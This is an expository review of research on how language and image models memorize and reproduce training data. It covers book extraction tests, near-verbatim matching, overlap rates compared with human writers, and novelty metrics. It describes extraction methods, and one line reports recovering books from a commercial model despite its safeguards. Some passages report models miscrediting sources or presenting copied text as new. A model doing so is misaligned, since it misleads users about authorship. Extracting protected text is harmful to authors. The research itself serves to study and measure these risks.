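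*LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism* concludes from this that misattribution is "intrinsic to the generation process". Models generally can't trace their output back to particular documents, and they often invent references when users ask for them. A search tool helps, but the documents it finds may not be the real source of a claim. The paper accepts that models sometimes attribute work correctly, though it doesn't measure how often they do. Its argument therefore shows only that a model can produce a passage without identifying the source.

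When a model names a source correctly without searching, it has probably learned the source as part of the content. Many web pages print a Bible verse next to its chapter and number, so a model can learn that the two go together. People have this kind of knowledge too, and can name the author of a famous line without having read the book. This knowledge is least likely to help with text that websites reprint without credit, because the training data contains many copies of the text but few that include its source.

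Wei and colleagues provide some evidence on how well models connect a text with the person behind it. They added conversations between users with made-up names and personalities to the training data, then gave the model a description of a personality and ten usernames to choose from. Its best accuracy was 34 percent, compared with 10 percent by chance, for conversations that appeared 64 times. When it had to choose the personality that matched a username, it did little better than guessing. The model had memorized the conversations, so it had retained what people said better than who they were. However, the test is harder than naming an author, because the descriptions were not in the training data and the model had to infer them from what each user said.

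A model's probabilities contain some information about whether a text was in its training data. This signal is roughly like familiarity in people, and it is unreliable for a similar reason. An idea may come to mind easily because someone has heard it before or because it is obvious, and a text may have a high probability because it was in the training data or because it is predictable. Morris and colleagues calculate that, for most modern models, loss alone is not enough to tell whether an average passage was in the training data. The signal is much clearer for text with many duplicates, which is also the text that models are most likely to regurgitate. A check on familiarity could therefore, in principle, catch many of the passages that models are likely to regurgitate, though it would not identify who wrote them.

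A model can copy unconsciously in the full sense only if it can believe that a passage is new, and generating text does not require such a belief. But a person who writes down an idea without considering its origin may not have formed a belief about it either, and experimenters still count the repeat as copying. They can then ask the person, or a model, where the material came from. A model that reproduces a passage from its training data and then says the passage is original has made the same false claim as an unconscious copier, whether or not it has beliefs. Researchers could measure how often this happens with models like those of Wei and colleagues, because they know exactly what the training data contained.

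*LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism* describes a different pattern in scientific work. Models usually avoid claiming a result as their own discovery. When a user asks, the model reports that it couldn't find the result by searching, and the user wrongly concludes that the material the model copied is new. Participants in the study by Zindulka and colleagues made a similar mistake when they took a chatbot's ideas for their own, but they were wrong about who had the idea rather than whether it was new.

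## Extraction tests on what models have stored

In most of the training experiments, researchers controlled or knew the model's training data. Companies that release models often don't disclose this data, but researchers can still find out some of what these models have memorized by giving them the beginning of a passage and checking whether they continue it word for word.

### The standard test and extraction probability

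In the usual test, researchers give a model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage and count the passage as extracted if the model continues with exactly the other 50. They mostly test models that have only learned to continue text, because a chatbot may reply to a passage instead of continuing it.

In the simplest version, the sampling procedure always takes the most probable next token, so each passage gives a yes or a no. This can miss a memorized passage, because the match fails if the correct token is only the second most probable at a single step. Researchers therefore also calculate the extraction probability, which is the chance that the model continues the passage as the original does. If the tokens of the passage are *z*<sub>1</sub> to *z*<sub>100</sub>, it is

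*p* = Pr(*z*<sub>51</sub> | *z*<sub>1</sub> … *z*<sub>50</sub>) × Pr(*z*<sub>52</sub> | *z*<sub>1</sub> … *z*<sub>51</sub>) × … × Pr(*z*<sub>100</sub> | *z*<sub>1</sub> … *z*<sub>99</sub>)

Each factor is the probability of the correct next token, given all the correct tokens before it. Researchers can compute all fifty probabilities by running the passage through the model once, without generating any text. Many researchers count only the 40 most probable tokens at each step, as a common sampling procedure does. If the correct token falls outside those 40 even once, *p* is zero.

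A product of fifty probabilities is usually tiny. If the model gives every correct token a probability of 90 percent, *p* is only 0.9<sup>50</sup>, or about 0.5 percent. Even an extraction probability of 0.1 percent requires the model to give the correct tokens an average probability of about 87 percent.

If someone gives the model the same opening *n* times, the chance of getting the original continuation at least once is

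1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

For example, if *p* is 0.01, the chance of at least one copy in 100 tries is 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 63 percent. If *p* is 0.001, it takes about 3,000 tries to have a 95 percent chance of at least one copy.

### Two hundred books and fourteen models

In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) measured extraction probabilities throughout 200 books for 14 models whose weights anyone can download. The books came from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books that several developers are known to have used for training. The researchers picked 100 at random and chose the other 100 themselves, including popular titles, obscure ones and books by authors who were suing Meta.

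They started a new 100-token passage every ten characters, which gave about 27,000 overlapping passages for *The Great Gatsby*. They counted a passage as extracted if *p* was at least 0.1 percent. A book's coverage is the share of its characters that fall in the second half of at least one extracted passage. The table gives the coverage of six books in five of the models. The number in each model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

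| Book | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 1 65B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 72B | Pythia 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 96.3% | 34.8% | 2.6% | 58.2% | 0.4% |
| *Nineteen Eighty-Four* | 81.2% | 67.3% | 16.2% | 30.6% | 1.9% |
| *The Alchemist* | 49.1% | 11.9% | 2.9% | 5.8% | 0.7% |
| *Beloved* | 12.5% | 1.9% | 0.5% | 1.6% | 0.1% |
| *The Da Vinci Code* | 10.1% | 1.5% | 0.4% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
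| *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

Most of the 200 books resemble *Sandman Slim*, a novel by one of the authors suing Meta, in that the researchers could extract little text from them, often just the copyright notice. At the other extreme, Llama 3.1 70B had memorized effectively all of *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. The book's coverage is only 81 percent because the Books3 edition includes a foreword and an appendix that the model had not memorized.

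An average hides these differences. The researchers drew passages at random from Books3 and estimated that Llama 3.1 70B had memorized only about 0.6 percent of them. That figure is useful for predicting whether the model has memorized a random passage, but it is badly misleading for either *Nineteen Eighty-Four* or *Sandman Slim*.

Models trained on the same books can also memorize different amounts of them. Meta trained both Llama 1 65B and Llama 3.1 70B, which are similar in size, on Books3, but the newer model's coverage of *Harry Potter* is nearly three times as high. The older model memorized much more of *Nineteen Eighty-Four* than of *Harry Potter*, while the newer one did the opposite. Knowing that a book was in the training data is therefore not enough to predict how much of it a model will memorize, which fits the experiments on repetition and training order.

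Coverage also depends on the threshold. For *Harry Potter* in Llama 3.1 70B, it falls from 96 percent to 75 percent if *p* must be at least 10 percent, and to 43 percent if *p* must be at least 50 percent. Even so, a large part of the book is in passages that the model would continue correctly at least half the time.

The coverage test supplies a new piece of the original each time, so high coverage doesn't mean that anyone can get a whole book out of a model. The researchers therefore started Llama 3.1 70B with only the characters "Mr. and Mrs. D" and had it continue from its own output. They used beam search, which follows several continuations at once and keeps the most probable ones. The model produced a nearly exact copy of the 304-page *Harry Potter* book, with a similarity of 0.992, where 1 is a perfect match. The researchers had to add the chapter headings, because the model tended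 to stop at the end of a chapter. They describe the result as an extreme case that is not typical of the other books.

### How much exact matching misses

A single space can make an exact match fail. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) also counted continuations that differ from the original by up to five changed, added or missing tokens out of 50.

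A passage from *The Great Gatsby* shows how much a test can miss if it counts only exact copies. Given the opening, Llama 1 13B had a 14.3 percent chance of reproducing the rest exactly. The simplest version of the test would have recorded a failure, because it produces a continuation with small differences that was slightly more probable, at 14.8 percent. The exact copy and the many near-copies that the researchers found had a combined probability of at least 71.6 percent.

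Adding up the probabilities of every near-copy is impossible in practice. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are more than a trillion ways to change two tokens in a sequence of 50. The researchers instead used beam search to find the most probable continuations, then added up the probabilities of those close enough to the original. This method can miss near-copies but doesn't overcount them, so the true probability is at least as high as the total.

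They then tested OLMo 2 32B on 10,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data. The table gives the share of passages they could extract.

| Version of the test | Exact copies only | Up to five tokens different |
|---|---|---|
| Most probable token at every step | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| Extraction probability of at least 0.1% | 1.42% | 2.57% |

Requiring an exact match misses about 45 percent of the passages counted in the bottom right cell, and the simplest test, in the top left, misses about three quarters of them. The rates stayed near zero for Wikipedia passages written after the model's training, so the looser rule's extra matches were not simply coincidences.

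Exact matching missed more passages as models got larger. On *The Great Gatsby*, allowing for small differences added 76 passages for the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 and 1,606 for the 70-billion-parameter version. Those 1,606 were more than a third of all the passages the researchers could extract from the larger model. For 1,289 of the 1,606, the exact continuation had a probability of zero. A typical difference was a space after a dash.

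In their survey *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models*, Satvaty, Verberne and Turkmen (2024) describe an earlier study with a similar result. It used a score for overlapping phrases to count close matches as well as exact ones, which could double the measured amount of memorization. But the score sometimes differed from human judgement about what counts as a copy.

Changing five tokens out of 50 is still too little to substantially reword a passage, so the near-verbatim rates are based on a much narrower definition of copying than the experiments on people.

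### Copies of images

Researchers also test image generators for memorization, but a generated picture rarely matches a training image in every pixel, so they need a rule for what counts as a copy. Most of these programs are diffusion models, which start with random noise and gradually turn it into a picture. *A Minimal Masked Diffusion Language Model as an Associative Memory* (2026) uses one such rule, which counts a generated image as a copy if it is much closer to the most similar training image than to the second most similar. This avoids counting a picture of plain blue sky, which might be close to many training images without copying any of them. The share of copies rose as the researchers trained the model on fewer images. They also hid 95 percent of a training image, much as the text test hides the second half of a passage, and models trained on small sets could restore the hidden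 part accurately.

Other researchers describe different degrees of copying. *A Novel Metric for Detecting Memorization in Generative Models for Brain MRI* (2025) distinguishes between duplicates, which differ from a training scan only in features such as noise, and similar scans with small anatomical differences. *Finding DoRI* (2025) reports partial copies by Stable Diffusion that repeat the background or an object from a training image but vary minor details such as textures.

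The measured rate depends heavily on repetition and on what researchers count. *From Modes to Memories* (2026) trained a model on a standard set of 50,000 small images, 64 of which were repeated between 2 and 800 times. The model then generated 50,000 images, and 16,605 of them (33 percent) were copies of a repeated image. The brain scan paper instead measures the share of training images that a model copies at least once. By that measure, the 64 repeated images would add at most 0.13 percentage points to the rate.

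When researchers don't add duplicate images to the training data, they may find no copying. *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (2026) reports that standard training on large datasets produces good images without any visible memorization, and suggests that copying would appear only after an impractical amount of training. But images from the web are often duplicated, which may explain why early studies found Stable Diffusion copying what *Filtering Memorization from Parameter-Space in Diffusion Models* (2026) calls a "non-trivial portion" of its training data.

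### Whether the prompt supplies the answer

In the text test, researchers give the model half of each passage, so the objection that the copy comes from the prompt could apply here too. A fluent model might guess the rest without having memorized it. A related objection is that a model picks tokens partly at random, so it could produce any text with enough tries.

Both objections predict that a model should do about as well on text it has never seen. In the book study, Cooper and colleagues tested this with books published in 2025, after the models' training had ended. They split one of them, the novel *Great Big Beautiful Life*, into about 62,000 overlapping passages. Apart from the copyright notice, Llama 3.1 70B had at most about a one in 10 quadrillion (10<sup>16</sup>) chance of producing the actual continuation of any passage. The prompt and the model's knowledge of English can therefore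 explain a probability of about that size, but the researchers counted a passage as extracted only if its probability was at least one in a thousand.

Lengthening the prompt from 50 to 800 tokens raised the coverage of *Beloved* in Llama 3.1 70B from 12.5 percent to nearly 80 percent. Longer prompts extracted nothing more from *Great Big Beautiful Life*, and only a little more from *This Is How You Lose Her*, which was in the training data but which the model had barely memorized. The extra context seems to help a model reproduce what it has already memorized, since prompts that simply gave the answer away should have had a similar effect on every book.

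The researchers also tested Phi 4, expecting no matches because its developers did not train it on whole copyrighted books, but it reproduced a few passages from one such book. The passages were quotations from the Bible, Malcolm X and Barack Obama that appear on many websites. Extraction can therefore show that a model has memorized a passage without showing which book or website it learned the passage from.

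Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, turned this kind of comparison into a statistical test. They first calculate extraction probabilities for *N* passages that the model has never seen but that are otherwise as similar as possible to the passage they want to test. Then they calculate

(1 + the number of unseen passages that score at least as high) / (*N* + 1)

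If none of 5,000 unseen passages scores as high, the chance that an unseen passage would do so is 1/5,001, or about 0.02 percent, provided that the comparison passages are a good match.

The test shows why length matters. The researchers gave OLMo 2 32B the first 50 tokens of Wikipedia passages from before and after its training ended. It correctly continued 7.5 percent of the older passages for ten tokens, but also about 1.8 percent of the newer ones, which it could not have memorized. About a quarter of the apparent extractions could therefore be ordinary prediction. For continuations of 50 tokens, it reproduced 0.74 percent of the older passages and only one of the 5,000 newer ones, and the researchers found that the text of that one had been in the training data.

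The comparison also reveals tests in which the prompt supplies the answer. When the researchers told a chatbot version of OLMo 2 to repeat a passage, it did so equally often with old and new text, as ChatGPT did with the *Star Trek* narration and its parody. The problem is less obvious with a method that searches for an artificial prompt that is shorter than the target text and makes a model produce it. This method got Llama 2 13B to output a famous quotation from the hockey player Wayne Gretzky. But it worked just as well with something the basketball player Jalen Brunson said in 2026, years after the model's training, so its success doesn't show that the model had memorized the Gretzky quotation, although it may have.

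Morris and colleagues found that, in models trained on enough text without duplicates, every successful extraction came from good prediction. Cooper and colleagues object to treating such results as a reason to distrust extraction in general. They argue that supposedly unseen text often has near-duplicates in the training data, and that a negative result for one test can't be applied to others. Both groups compare training text with unseen text, and they mainly disagree about how far the results generalize. If a model gives a 50-token passage from a well-known book a probability many orders of magnitude higher than it gives any passage from unseen books, that is strong evidence of memorization.

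A good comparison isn't always available. Arthur Conan Doyle will never write another Sherlock Holmes story, for example, so researchers would have to compare the existing stories with mysteries by other authors, which might be easier or harder to predict.

### Stored text and the copies that users receive

Extraction tests give a lower bound on what a model has memorized. A longer prompt or a different sampling procedure might extract a passage that a test missed, and the threshold of one in a thousand is deliberately strict. To see how much that threshold leaves out, Cooper and colleagues compared older books with recent ones by the same authors. For each pair, they set a new threshold at the highest probability that Llama 3.1 70B gave to any passage in the recent book, after removing quotations from older works. The table compares the resulting coverage with the figures from the 200-book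 study, which used the same model and passage length.

| Book | Coverage with *p* of at least 0.1% | Coverage above the matched book's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| *The Da Vinci Code* | 10.1% | 68.5% |
| *The Hunger Games* | 14.2% | 53.3% |
| *We Were Eight Years in Power* | 14.3% | 31.3% |

The new thresholds lie between 10<sup>−27</sup> and 10<sup>−21</sup>. Each depends on a single comparison book, so passages just above the threshold are weak evidence. But raising the thresholds by a factor of 100,000 makes only a moderate difference, and still leaves 55.6 percent of *The Da Vinci Code* above the threshold. In a fourth pair, the researchers found almost no sign that the model had memorized the older book, so the lower threshold doesn't make every book look memorized.

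Much of this text is impractical to extract. If a passage has a probability of 10<sup>−21</sup>, someone trying a thousand times a second would need nearly seven times the age of the universe to have a 95 percent chance of getting it once. The researchers therefore propose calling a passage extractable only if someone could almost certainly get it within a realistic number of tries. The model had apparently memorized most of *The Da Vinci Code*, but with a limit of 100,000 tries per passage, they could extract only 12.3 percent of the book exactly, or 18.7 percent if they allowed small differences.

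Even the extractable share doesn't measure how often users receive copies, because the tests use openings that few people would type. To extract a book 50 tokens at a time, someone would already need half of it. The share of users who receive a copy depends on how many enter the opening of a memorized passage, which the tests don't measure. If a million people entered the same opening and *p* was 0.1 percent, about 1,000 would get the original continuation.

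Some researchers have used prompts that don't come from the text they hope to find. Satvaty and colleagues describe a study by Nasr and colleagues, who gave several open models millions of five-token snippets from Wikipedia and looked for 50-token matches with the training data. Between 0.1 and 1 percent of the output was memorized text, and larger models produced more. Five random tokens are also unlike a normal request, but they give the model a much smaller hint than half a passage does.

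In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) recovered almost all of two copyrighted books from one commercial model despite its safeguards, but most of their attempts yielded 10 percent of a book or less.

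## Ordinary use: how much models and human writers repeat existing text

People who ask a chatbot for an explanation, a story or a letter usually expect the answer to be new. People write explanations and stories too, so researchers can look for existing text in human writing as well. *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models* (Aerni, Rando and colleagues, 2025) applies the same measure to chatbots and human writers. It studies non-adversarial reproduction, which is verbatim repetition of existing text in answers to requests that weren't designed to elicit it.

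### The prompts, the web index and the overlap rate

The researchers compiled 3,696 prompts for 15 writing tasks. Five tasks were creative (such as short stories, satire and travel blogs), five were expository (such as tutorials and encyclopedia articles), and five were argumentative (such as film reviews and letters of recommendation). The researchers took 1,000 story prompts and 1,000 questions from Reddit, but eleven of the tasks have only 20 prompts each. Every task has the same weight in the overall averages, so the 20 tutorial prompts count as much as the 1,000 story prompts.

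The eleven main models were versions of OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 3 and 3.5, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Google's Gemini 1.5. They all date from 2024, and their developers have released much stronger models since. The developers didn't disclose the training data, so the researchers searched for matches in an index of 10 terabytes of public web text, collected up to March 2022. This search would miss any newer or private text the models repeated.

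Any two texts share short strings, so the researchers counted only matches of at least 50 characters, or about eight or nine words. This is a much looser standard than the 50 tokens (150 to 200 characters) common in extraction tests. Some matches are distinctive, such as GPT-4o's "frequency of the microwaves matches the natural f", which appears on only a handful of web pages. Others are stock phrases like "Just when we thought things couldn't get any worse".

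The main measure is the overlap rate, the share of a text's characters that lie in such strings. If *L*<sub>*i*</sub> is the length of the longest matching string that contains character *i*, the overlap rate of a text with *n* characters is

(number of characters with *L*<sub>*i*</sub> ≥ 50) / *n*

For example, a 2,000-character answer has an overlap rate of 10 percent whether it contains four 50-character clichés or one 200-character copy. Aerni and colleagues therefore also reported the lengths of the matches. If a match included words from the prompt, they subtracted the shared part from its length, so that a model would not get a high score just for repeating a quotation the user had supplied.

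### How much the models repeated

The models' average overlap rates ranged from about 7 percent for Gemini 1.5 to just over 15 percent for Claude 3 Opus. All the Claude and Llama models were above 10 percent. To check that their prompts were not unusual, the researchers also searched 72,839 answers from two public collections of real conversations with chatbots. The answers came from older models, such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, but the overlap rates were similar.

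Overlap depended more on the task than on the model. Expository writing had 3 to 10 times as much overlap as creative writing, depending on the model, and encyclopedia articles averaged more than 27 percent. Half of the stories written from Reddit prompts contained no match. There are fewer natural ways to define a polysaccharide than to begin a story, so some of this difference may be coincidence.

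Almost every answer contained a 30-character match, but only about 2.5 percent contained one of 100 characters, and about 0.01 percent contained one of 1,000. Claude 3 Opus repeated 1,170 characters of a Wikipedia article on black holes, and Claude 3 Haiku repeated 1,024 characters of code from a tutorial on setting up a web server. For six of nine models, the longest match contained code, although no prompt had directly asked for it. In a few answers almost every character matched, usually because the model had joined long passages from several sources. Telling the models to be original lowered the average rates but did not prevent all the long copies.

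The overlap rate includes correctly credited quotations as well as uncredited ones, so some matches are legitimate. A news report, for example, may quote a politician. But the models credited quotations unreliably, and sometimes named the wrong source or none.

### What the human writers repeated

Aerni and colleagues compared the models' output with texts that people had posted from May 2024 onwards, because much human writing from before 2022 is in the index and would match itself. They collected 1,000 stories from a Reddit forum for fiction, 1,000 answers from a forum where people explain things in simple terms, and 4,388 reviews of 242 films from IMDb. The models wrote stories from the same prompts, answered the same questions and reviewed the same films.

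The median overlap rate for the human texts was zero on all three tasks, so at least half of them contained no 50-character match. The models' medians were as high as 7.5 percent, and among the models only the GPT models had a median of zero, and only for stories. Every model had a higher average rate than the human writers on stories and explanations.

People do sometimes repeat existing text, even though the median is zero. In a separate analysis of how predictable the matching strings were, the researchers took one matching string from every text that had a suitable one. They found such strings in 2,027 of the 6,388 human texts (about 32 percent) and in about 68 percent of the model texts, though the model figure includes tasks that had no human texts. By this rough comparison, a model's answer is about twice as likely as a human text to contain at least one match.

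The same analysis suggests that many of the matches are common phrases. The researchers used a small language model to measure perplexity, which is lower for more predictable text. In the human texts, the median was 278 for matching strings and 415 for other strings. In the models' texts, it was 282 and 370. The matching strings were more predictable than the rest, and about equally predictable whether a person or a model had written them.

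Nobody knows what the human writers had read or what they believed about their own sentences, so a match in a Reddit story could be a coincidence, a half-remembered line or something the writer pasted in. Some people may have written their 2024 posts with a chatbot's help, which would probably raise the human rate. Even so, most of the human texts had no overlap. Unconscious word-for-word copying of even eight or nine words from the web must therefore be uncommon in this kind of writing, as Taylor suspected. The overlap rate doesn't measure how often people repeated ideas in new words.

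### The copied film reviews

Film reviews are the exception. The human reviews had an average overlap rate of more than 7 percent but a median of zero. A few texts with very high rates can raise an average well above the median, so the researchers looked for the source of the longest match in each of the 135 human reviews with an overlap rate of at least 80 percent. Of these, 101 contained verbatim copies of older IMDb reviews, and another 21 were copies of reviews on other websites.

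Aerni and colleagues call this blatant plagiarism, and it seems unlikely that someone would reproduce most of a review by accident. They argue that people without internet access would probably copy even less, and that the true gap between people and models is therefore larger than they measured.

However, the 135 reviews don't explain the whole average. They make up 3.1 percent of the 4,388 reviews, so if every review counts equally, they can add at most 3.1 percentage points, even if every character in them matched. The other 4 points or so must come from reviews with lower overlap rates, whose sources the researchers did not report checking. Some of these reviewers may have copied a paragraph instead of a whole review, and others may have used stock phrases of film criticism or quoted a famous line from the film. The average for human reviews without deliberate copying is therefore uncertain.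 A few extreme texts hardly affect the medians.

### News events before and after training

A model could have a higher overlap rate than people without memorizing much, because it uses conventional phrases more often. To test this, the researchers asked the models to write news articles about real events. Twenty prompts were about events from before the models' training ended, and twenty were about later events. The models could not have memorized articles about the later events, so any overlap in what they wrote about them must come from common news phrases or from text about something else.

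The overlap rate was almost twice as high for the earlier events, so nearly half of the overlap in those articles was beyond what the models produced for events they had never seen. The researchers concluded that memorization significantly influences the overlap rate. The difference could understate how much of the overlap comes from memorization, because a model can also reuse memorized sentences from old articles when writing about a later event.

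The web index could also exaggerate the difference. It ends in March 2022, so it contains articles about the earlier events but none about the later ones. One matching string, from Gemini 1.5 Flash, describes a storm "which made landfall near Rockport on Friday, Aug". Anyone who writes about that storm will need the same place and date, and will probably match an indexed page. A journalist's articles might therefore also show more overlap for the earlier events. The researchers had no human news articles to compare, so it isn't clear how much of the doubling is due to the index.

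This control is evidence that the models' overlap is not all coincidence, but it doesn't show how much of a typical 10 percent overlap rate comes from memorization. The longest matches are better evidence of memorization, because a 1,170-character match with a Wikipedia article would not happen by chance.

### Later tests with ordinary prompts

Later researchers have repeated parts of this design with other models, but without human writers. In *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026), Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech replaced the web index with the models' actual training data. This limited them to three models whose developers had published all of it: Comma (7 billion parameters), DFM Decoder (7 billion) and OLMo 3 (32 billion). They gave each model different kinds of input and counted the outputs that contained at least 50 consecutive tokens from the training data.

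| What the model received | Share of outputs with a 50-token match |
|---|---|
| An everyday sentence | 0.4% to 0.9% |
| A sentence on a subject close to the training data | 1.4% to 2.8% |
| The first 50 tokens of a training document | 9.0% to 13.6% |
| No prompt | 1.9% to 41.4% |

Models produced far fewer long copies when prompted with ordinary sentences than with the openings used in extraction tests. Surprisingly, OLMo 3 produced a long match in 41.4 percent of its outputs when it had no prompt (last row). Most of the long matches were duplicated material, such as software licences, code and templates. A model with no subject to write about apparently often reproduces the text that appeared most often in its training data.

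These were base models, which lack the further training that developers give a chatbot. Barmina and colleagues warn against applying their results to chatbots because that training could increase or decrease copying. The everyday sentences they used were also not a sample of what users type.

They also found, incidentally, that the number of matches depends on the size of the collection. Before the test, they removed every prompt that appeared in full in the training data. This eliminated 358 of 2,000 everyday English sentences for Comma and 826 for OLMo 3, whose training data is more than ten times as large. The sentences came from a public website, so the larger collection may include more pages from it. Even so, a search for overlap will find more in a bigger index, so overlap rates from different indexes are not directly comparable.

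*Mimir* (2026) describes a similar audit of a model with fewer than 2 billion parameters. After 1,000 ordinary prompts in Danish and English, the auditors found two matches of 50 or more tokens. They divide the matches by the number of training documents they checked, which gives rates as low as 0.0000029 percent. Dividing by the number of prompts instead gives 0.2 percent, which is closer to how often a user would receive copied text.

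*StoryScope* (2026) gave newer chatbots prompts derived from human stories and compared each model's story with the original. The two shared a string of at least 13 words or tokens, beyond what mismatched human stories shared, in 0.43 percent of cases for Kimi K2.5 and 1.17 percent for Gemini 3 Flash, with GPT-5.4, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in between. These rates are much lower than those of the 2024 models, but they don't show that newer models copy less, because the researchers compared each story with only one other text and would have missed a paragraph copied from a different story.

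Lawsuits have also produced figures from real conversations. OpenAI said its expert found 24 verbatim outputs in 20 million chats, or 0.00012 percent, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). Microsoft told the court that 59,545 of 8.2 million Copilot chat logs, or 0.73 percent, shared at least 16 words with the publishers' news content (Abu-Fadel, *Microsoft says Copilot chat logs undercut New York Times copyright claims*, 2026). Microsoft's rate is about 6,000 times OpenAI's, probably more because the companies counted matches differently than because their chatbots behave differently.

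Both figures come from defendants in the lawsuit. *Explaining regurgitation* (Rijo, 2026) notes that the 0.00012 percent rate is disputed. The publishers have also accused OpenAI of deleting chat logs and of concealing for two years that it had tools to search them, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. Even if the figures are accurate, they don't contradict the overlap rates in the 2024 models, because a publisher's lawsuit concerns a small part of the web. Nobody has reported how often human writers would match the same articles.

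### The Creativity Index and other measures of novelty

Other researchers instead measure how much of a text is new. They usually count its *n*-grams, sequences of *n* consecutive words or tokens, and treat the text as more novel if fewer of them appear in the training data. McCoy and colleagues introduced this measure for language models in 2023, in a set of analyses called RAVEN. They found that GPT-2, a much earlier OpenAI model, tended to copy large chunks of its training data, according to *Death of the Novel(ty)* (Saakyan, Kim and colleagues, 2025).

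The length of the *n*-grams matters a great deal. Almost every two-word sequence has appeared before, and almost no 20-word sequence has. Lu, Sclar and colleagues (2024), in *AI as Humanity's Salieri*, avoided having to choose one length by combining many of them in what they call the Creativity Index. For each minimum length *L*, they calculated the share of a text's words that don't belong to any sequence of *L* or more words found on the web. If 60 of a text's 100 words are in matches of at least five words, for example, its uniqueness at *L* = 5 is 40 percent. The Creativity Index is the sum over a range of lengths:

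Creativity Index = uniqueness at *L* + uniqueness at *L* + 1 + uniqueness at *L* + 2 + …

The researchers searched 900 million web documents for matches with excerpts from books, popular poems and famous speeches. They also gave models such as ChatGPT and Llama 2 the first sentence of a human text and had them write their own version. The human texts scored higher on the index than the models' texts, by 52.2 percent for novels, 31.1 percent for poems and 115.3 percent for speeches, an average of 66.2 percent. These percentages compare index scores and don't mean that the models copied 66 percent more.

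The models' matches also came from fewer web documents. Covering half the words in a text with matching passages took an average of 41.2 documents for human texts and 13.4 for the models' texts. Common phrases should be spread over many documents, so this suggests that the models' texts resemble particular documents more closely than the human texts do. It doesn't show that the models had memorized those documents, since the same passages may appear elsewhere.

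Famous texts are often copied on the web, so they would match copies of themselves. For human texts older than their web collection, Lu and colleagues therefore removed every document that copied, quoted or cited the text. They did not need to do this for the models' texts, so the human texts had slightly fewer documents to match. Most of their human writers were also professionals or historical figures. Aerni and colleagues used posts that ordinary internet users wrote after the index's cutoff date. Both teams found that people repeat existing text less than models do, so neither the removal of documents nor professional skill is likely to be the whole explanation.

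Human writers also differ from one another. Classic novels scored 21.6 percent higher on the Creativity Index than popular young adult fiction, and *The Hunger Games* scored 35.4 percent higher than *Twilight*. The size of the gap between people and models therefore depends on which writers the researchers choose.

### Where the comparisons disagree

Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues (2025) also concluded in *Beyond Memorization* that models write less novel text than people, but their figures for originality alone are mixed. They compared human answers from existing datasets with answers from several open models, including OLMo 7B and its chatbot version, OLMo 7B Instruct. The table gives the share of 6-grams that did not appear in the model's training data.

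| Task | Human reference | OLMo 7B | OLMo 7B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finishing a children's story | 64.1% | 61.9% | 68.0% |
| Writing a line of poetry | 46.2% | 56.9% | 86.6% |
| Solving a practical problem with odd tools | 80.3% | 74.7% | 78.1% |

The chatbot version was more original than people on two of the three tasks, and the difference was very large on poetry. One possible reason is that some of the human lines, which came from an existing dataset, were already on the web and matched their own copies there.

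The conclusion that people write more novel text depends on the researchers' decision to include quality in their definition of novelty. They calculated novelty as the harmonic mean of originality and a quality score from GPT-4o, so a low score on either one lowers the result. On the practical problems, the chatbot version's originality was close to the human level, but its quality was only 0.62, compared with 0.91 for people. Its novelty score was therefore much lower, although it had repeated only slightly more of its training data. A lower novelty score does not necessarily mean that a model copies more.

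The studies also differ on how training a base model to be a chatbot affects its originality. Lu and colleagues found that this training lowered the Creativity Index by an average of 30.1 percent across three pairs of models, whereas Padmakumar and colleagues found that it made OLMo 7B more original. Padmakumar and colleagues suggest that the results differ because they searched the model's own training data, while the Creativity Index uses a general collection of web text. A chatbot might learn a conventional style that matches many web pages without copying more of its training data. But they compared only one pair of models, so the question remains open.

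Searching for matching words also misses paraphrases. When Lu and colleagues included close paraphrases, the human advantage on novels grew from 52.2 to 102.5 percent. But *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity* (2025), by Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues, found little or no gap between people and models in how closely the meaning of their text matched the training data. For each part of a text, the researchers found the training passage closest in meaning and divided its similarity score by the median score for human writing. A result of 1 means the model's text is as similar to the training data as human text is. SmolLM, a family of small models, scored about 1 when given 1,000 tokens of a human document to continue, and a newer version, SmolLM2, scored slightly higher. Both repeated more when they had no document to continue, much as OLMo 3 did without a prompt.

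The two methods differ in how much the prompt determines the content. A thousand tokens of someone else's document determine much of what a good continuation will be about, while after a single opening sentence the model has to supply most of the content itself. The SmolLM models also have at most 1.7 billion parameters, so they probably memorize less than the chatbots in the other studies. Still, the result shows that text can overlap more in wording without overlapping more in content.

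### Whether unusual wording is creative

Saakyan and colleagues object to using *n*-gram novelty as a measure of creativity. Psychologists usually require a creative idea to be both new and appropriate, and a random string of words is only new. The researchers asked 26 professional writers to judge expressions in 50 passages of fiction from the *New Yorker* and 50 passages by OLMo models on the same subjects. An expression counted as creative if a writer thought it was original and made sense both by itself and in context.

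Expressions with more unusual wording were more likely to be judged creative. Yet about 91 percent of the judgements on the quarter of expressions with the highest *n*-gram novelty were "not creative". This largely reflects how rarely the writers found any expression creative, which they did in only 7 percent of all their judgements. About a quarter of the expressions that at least one writer found creative had below-average *n*-gram novelty. One was "Even when you're here, you're not here", which uses ordinary words to describe an emotionally distant partner.

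The more novel an OLMo expression was, the less likely the writers were to think it made sense in context. The human passages showed no such relationship. A model can therefore raise its novelty score on an *n*-gram test by using expressions that make less sense in context.

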